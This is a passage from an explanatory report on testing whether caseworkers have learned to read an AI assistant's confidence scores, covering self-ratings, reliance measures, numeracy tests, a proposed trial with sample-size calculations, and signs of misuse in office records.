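Students who had learned the double tree saw their scores fall from 72% to 57% in eight weeks, so a refresher after about two months is reasonable, though no experiment here tested that interval. The refresher can take half an hour and cover two alert problems and 20 recent cases. Learners should keep a blank double tree on their desks between sessions.

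The office also needs a refresher whenever the supplier changes the model, the prompt or the way it calculates the score. Staff who have learned to read 90% as 80% will keep doing so even if the update has fixed the problem. *Learning to Trust* kept its AI the same for all 50 trials, so it doesn't show how quickly people unlearn an old pattern. The trainer should tell staff what has changed, show the old and new results side by side and give them new cases to practise on. Those cases must come from the new version, so someone has to check a batch of its answers before the refresher.

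## Testing whether people have learned to read the numbers

A form asking caseworkers whether they now understand the assistant's scores would reflect how they felt more than what they had learned, though it would be the easiest way to evaluate the half-day course. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (2010), a meta-analysis covering education and workplace training, found that people's ratings of their own knowledge were most strongly related to their motivation and satisfaction, and only moderately to their learning. Even when learners had practised rating themselves and received feedback on their ratings, the ratings were less strongly related to learning than to motivation.

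### What self-ratings miss

The survey on Emmerson and colleagues' dashboard of AI safety scores has this weakness. The 21 participants explored the dashboard freely, then rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. Sixteen gave a 4 or 5 to the statement that they understood how "capability weights" affect the ranking. Users set these weights with a slider, and the further they move it, the more points a model loses for being capable, however safely it behaves.

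The survey could have tested whether those 16 people were right by asking which of two models scores higher if both behave equally safely and the slider is at its maximum. The correct answer is the less capable model. The survey included no such questions, and the researchers say they measured only perceived understanding.

Studies that compared people's estimates of their own performance with their actual performance often found a gap. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.32 between them, where 1 would be a perfect match. In *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), a study of human resources managers, those who rated their AI literacy highly were confident but did worse on questions about what the system's explanations meant. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200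 people to predict an AI's decisions from highlighted parts of a graph. People's ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct. Self-ratings may therefore be least informative when the material is misleading, which is when trainers most need to know whether people understand it.

Professionals can also misread displays in their own field. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed nurses and shift planners forecasts of staffing needs with 95% prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted the intervals. They generally liked the explanations that came with the system's scheduling advice, but the explanations did not significantly affect their confidence or how much advice they accepted.

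Asking people how much they rely on an AI is slightly more useful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the system followed its advice more often, with a correlation of about 0.43. But the correlation doesn't show whether they followed the advice when it was right.

### Four levels of test

A trainer can test four skills, from restating a number to acting on it.

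| Skill | Sample item | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restate the number | A fraud detector has a detection rate of 80%. Complete the sentence: "Of every 100 ____, it flags 80." | Fraudulent applications |
| Compute from it | Of 2,000 applications, 1% are fraudulent. The detector flags 80% of these and 5% of the others. What share of flags are real? | 16 of 115, or 14% |
| Tell right outputs from wrong ones | Here are 20 past answers with their scores and case files. Mark each answer right or wrong. | The known outcomes |
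| Decide at stated costs | A calibrated score is 90%. A check costs 1 and would catch any error. A wrong decision costs 8. Do you accept the answer or check it? What if a wrong decision costs 20? | Accept at 8, check at 20 |

The trainer should report the four results separately, because people can pass one level and fail another. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it was using. *Cancer screening risk literacy of physicians in training* scored five comprehension questions, then asked separately how large the benefits and harms of a screening programme seemed and whether the physician would recommend it. Separate results can show whether a poor decision came from misreading the figures or from weighing them differently.

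The first two levels need open-ended questions, since guessing among four options scores 25% on average. The third needs both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Suppose 10 of the 20 answers are wrong, and a trainee marks 8 of those as wrong, along with 3 of the right ones. Her detection rate is 80% and her false alarm rate is 30%. If she had marked all 20 as wrong, she would have caught every error, but with a false alarm rate of 100%.

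At the fourth level, a trainee who gives the same answer to both versions isn't using the costs. The two possible mistakes also waste different amounts. When a wrong decision costs 8, accepting costs 0.8 on average and checking costs 1, so checking unnecessarily wastes 0.2. When a wrong decision costs 20, accepting costs 2 on average, so failing to check wastes 1. For this reason, Guo and colleagues recommend measuring mistakes by what they cost. The trainer can add up the waste across all items instead of counting the mistakes.

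### Measuring reliance on 40 disagreements

To see what an operator does when the assistant contradicts her, which a written test doesn't show, researchers measure two rates. *Relative AI reliance* is how often she switches to the assistant's answer when only the assistant was right, and *relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her own when only she was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes both, along with simpler measures such as accuracy and the share of decisions that match the assistant's.

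Suppose a caseworker judges 200 yes-or-no cases before the course and another 200 after it. In each set, her first answer matches the assistant's in 160 cases, and that shared answer is right in 140 of them. In the 40 cases where they disagree, the assistant is right in 25 and she is right in 15.

| | Before the course | After the course |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to correct advice | 15 of 25 (60%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
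| Held firm against wrong advice | 12 of 15 (80%) | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Right on the 40 disagreements | 27 | 29 |
| Accuracy on all 200 cases | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Final answers matching the assistant's | 89% | 97% |

Accuracy and agreement both rose, so reporting only those figures would make the course look successful. But the caseworker now accepts 10 wrong answers that she had a chance to reject, up from 3. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her decisions are still slightly better overall, because she also rejects 9 fewer right answers. If accepting wrong advice does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the course has made her decisions worse.

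Her accuracy also depends a lot on the assistant. If she had followed it every time, she would have been right in 82.5% of cases. An update that made the assistant more accurate could raise her score even if she had learned nothing.

Explanations had a similar effect in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). In two comparisons, adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations made people follow the AI more, but there was no sign that people got better at spotting its mistakes.

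Many studies report only measures that can hide this. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, but only 10 reported relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance.

Forty disagreements are only enough to detect large changes in one person. The caseworker's rate of holding firm fell by 47 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 31, so a fall of 20 points could have been due to chance.

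### What a numeracy test can tell a trainer

A trainer may also want to know how good learners are with numbers in general. *Measuring Risk Literacy* (Cokely, Galesic and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four questions and takes less than five minutes. One question requires the same calculation as a predictive value. In a forest, 20% of mushrooms are red. A red mushroom has a 20% chance of being poisonous, and any other has a 5% chance. Learners have to work out how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red. Of 100 mushrooms, 4 are red and poisonous and 4 are poisonous but not red, so the answer is 50%.

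The researchers designed the test for educated people because most of them got nearly full marks on older tests. In a sample of 300 people, mostly current or former students in Berlin, it predicted how well they understood everyday risks, such as claims about toothpaste or cancer screening. The quarter who scored highest on the test's four questions answered 84% of the risk questions correctly, compared with 66% for the lowest quarter.

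General practitioners in Germany did well on the test but badly on a problem from their own work. In *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020) report that 84 of them averaged 2.33 out of 4, compared with 1.6 for Cokely and colleagues' Berlin sample. The doctors were also given figures for breast cancer screening and asked for the predictive value, which was 9.2%. Only 23.5% got it right, and 71.6% gave an answer above 80%. Those who got it right had averaged 3.00 on the test, compared with 2.11 for the others, so the test did measure something relevant. But a trainer would not have guessed from the overall average of 2.33 that most of these doctors would be so far off. Only about one in ten of the doctors contacted took part, and Friederichs and colleagues suspect that those who did were more confident with numbers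 than the rest.

The test is also too short to judge individuals precisely. Its reliability, a measure of how consistently the questions rank people, was 0.59, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. It can be too hard for a general audience. When Cokely and colleagues gave it to 1,612 people from an American online panel, 49% scored in the lowest of its four bands. *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting* therefore used a seven-question version that adds three easier items. That version had a reliability of 0.69 in *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?*.

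The seven-question version is a sensible choice for a benefits office. The trainer can give it before the course to see who may need more help, then use the scores afterwards to check whether less numerate staff learned as much as the others. It is a poor way to decide who passes, because it includes nothing about the office's own system. Repeating it after the course is also a poor way to measure what staff learned, since they could get better at reading the assistant's scores without improving on the test's unrelated questions, such as those about mushrooms.

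### A trial that would test transfer

None of the experiments described so far shows that training changes how working operators use their own system months later. A trial that could show this would randomly assign operators to one of four groups:

| | Current percentage on screen | Count with its reference class on screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated course of the same length | Neither | Format only |
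| Half-day course | Training only | Both |

The unrelated course matters because people improve just from taking a test twice, as the TrainBayes students who took no course did.

All four groups would judge recorded cases from their own office's assistant, so the trial would not affect any applicant. For each case, operators would answer alone, then see the assistant's answer and score, and then decide. Baer and colleagues gave participants feedback on 20 practice cases but none on the 20 test cases, and the trial should also withhold feedback during its tests.

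| When | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Before the course | Numeracy test, four-level test and 40 cases |
| One week after | Four-level test with new questions and 40 unseen cases |
| Eight weeks after | Another 40 unseen cases |
| After a change | 40 cases from an updated model, and alerts with a new base rate |

The last test separates people who have learned a method from those who have memorised a fact. Suppose operators practise with a detector that catches 80% of frauds and flags 10% of honest applications, in an office where 10% of applications are fraudulent. If a missed fraud costs five times as much as a needless investigation, an alert is worth investigating when it has more than a 17% chance of being real. About 47% of alerts are real, so operators should investigate them. The trainer then announces that the share of applications that are fraudulent has fallen to 1%. Only 7% of alerts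 are now real, and operators should dismiss them unless something else in the file looks suspicious. Operators who have only memorised that about half of alerts are real will keep investigating.

#### How many operators

The main outcome could be how often operators accept a wrong answer at eight weeks. In the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, people switched to wrong advice about half the time, so suppose the trial should be able to detect a fall from 50% to 35%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the standard formula gives the number of independent decisions needed on each side of the comparison:

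(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 0.65) ÷ (0.5 − 0.35)² = 166

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, because some people accept nearly everything. Suppose each operator faces 10 wrong answers, and the correlation between one person's decisions is 0.2. The 166 must then be multiplied by

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

That makes about 465 decisions, or 47 operators, in each group. The 0.2 is a guess and should be replaced with an estimate from a small pilot. Giving everyone 30 wrong answers instead of 10 would only reduce the number of operators needed in each group from 47 to 38, so recruiting more people is more useful than lengthening the test.

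Each question about the four groups needs a different number of people. The last column allows for a quarter of them dropping out.

| Question | Operators who finish | Operators to recruit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does training help, averaged over both screens? | 96 | 128 |
| Do both together beat neither? | 188 | 252 |
| Does training help 15 points more with one screen than with the other? | 376 | 504 |

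A trial with 128 operators could also test whether the new screen helps, averaged over people with and without the training. A single benefits office is unlikely to have that many caseworkers, so several offices using the same assistant would have to take part. Each operator should get a different selection from a large pool of cases. Otherwise one unusually tempting wrong answer could determine the result, as a single image nearly did in Cao and colleagues' study.

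### Signs of failure in service

Offices that can't run a trial can still watch for warning signs in their records. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An operator overrides answers scored 90% as often as those scored 60% | The scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones | The scores' discrimination on recent cases |
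| An operator dismisses every alert | Real cases are too rare for alerts to be worth acting on | A sample of the dismissed alerts |
| An operator accepts every answer | The assistant is more accurate than she is at every score | Her accuracy without the assistant |
| Decisions stay the same after the error rate changes | The best decision is the same at both rates | The threshold for acting |

Overrides unrelated to the score could mean that staff have stopped relying on it, as some participants in *Learning to Trust* did when the AI's confidence was reversed. Evaluators can use the predictive value of alerts to judge whether an operator has dismissed too many in a row. If 7% of alerts are real, 50 in a row will all be false only about 3% of the time, so an operator who has dismissed 50 in a row has almost certainly dismissed a real one.

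An office that tracks only one kind of mistake can take a failure for an improvement. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, both models gave correct advice in half of the cases. Participants resisted wrong advice 75% of the time with the skewed model, compared with 58% with the balanced one. They did better with the skewed model on this measure because they mostly ignored its advice, even when it was correct. Of the 46 participants who used it, 45 switched to correct advice less than a third of the time.

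To measure both rates, the office needs to know what caseworkers thought before they saw the assistant's answer, which most software doesn't record. In one case in 20, the office could hide the answer until the caseworker has recorded their own, then ask a senior colleague to settle any disagreement. With 500 cases a week and disagreements in a fifth of those sampled, this would give about 40 disagreements every eight weeks, enough to notice a large change across the office but not to judge any one caseworker.
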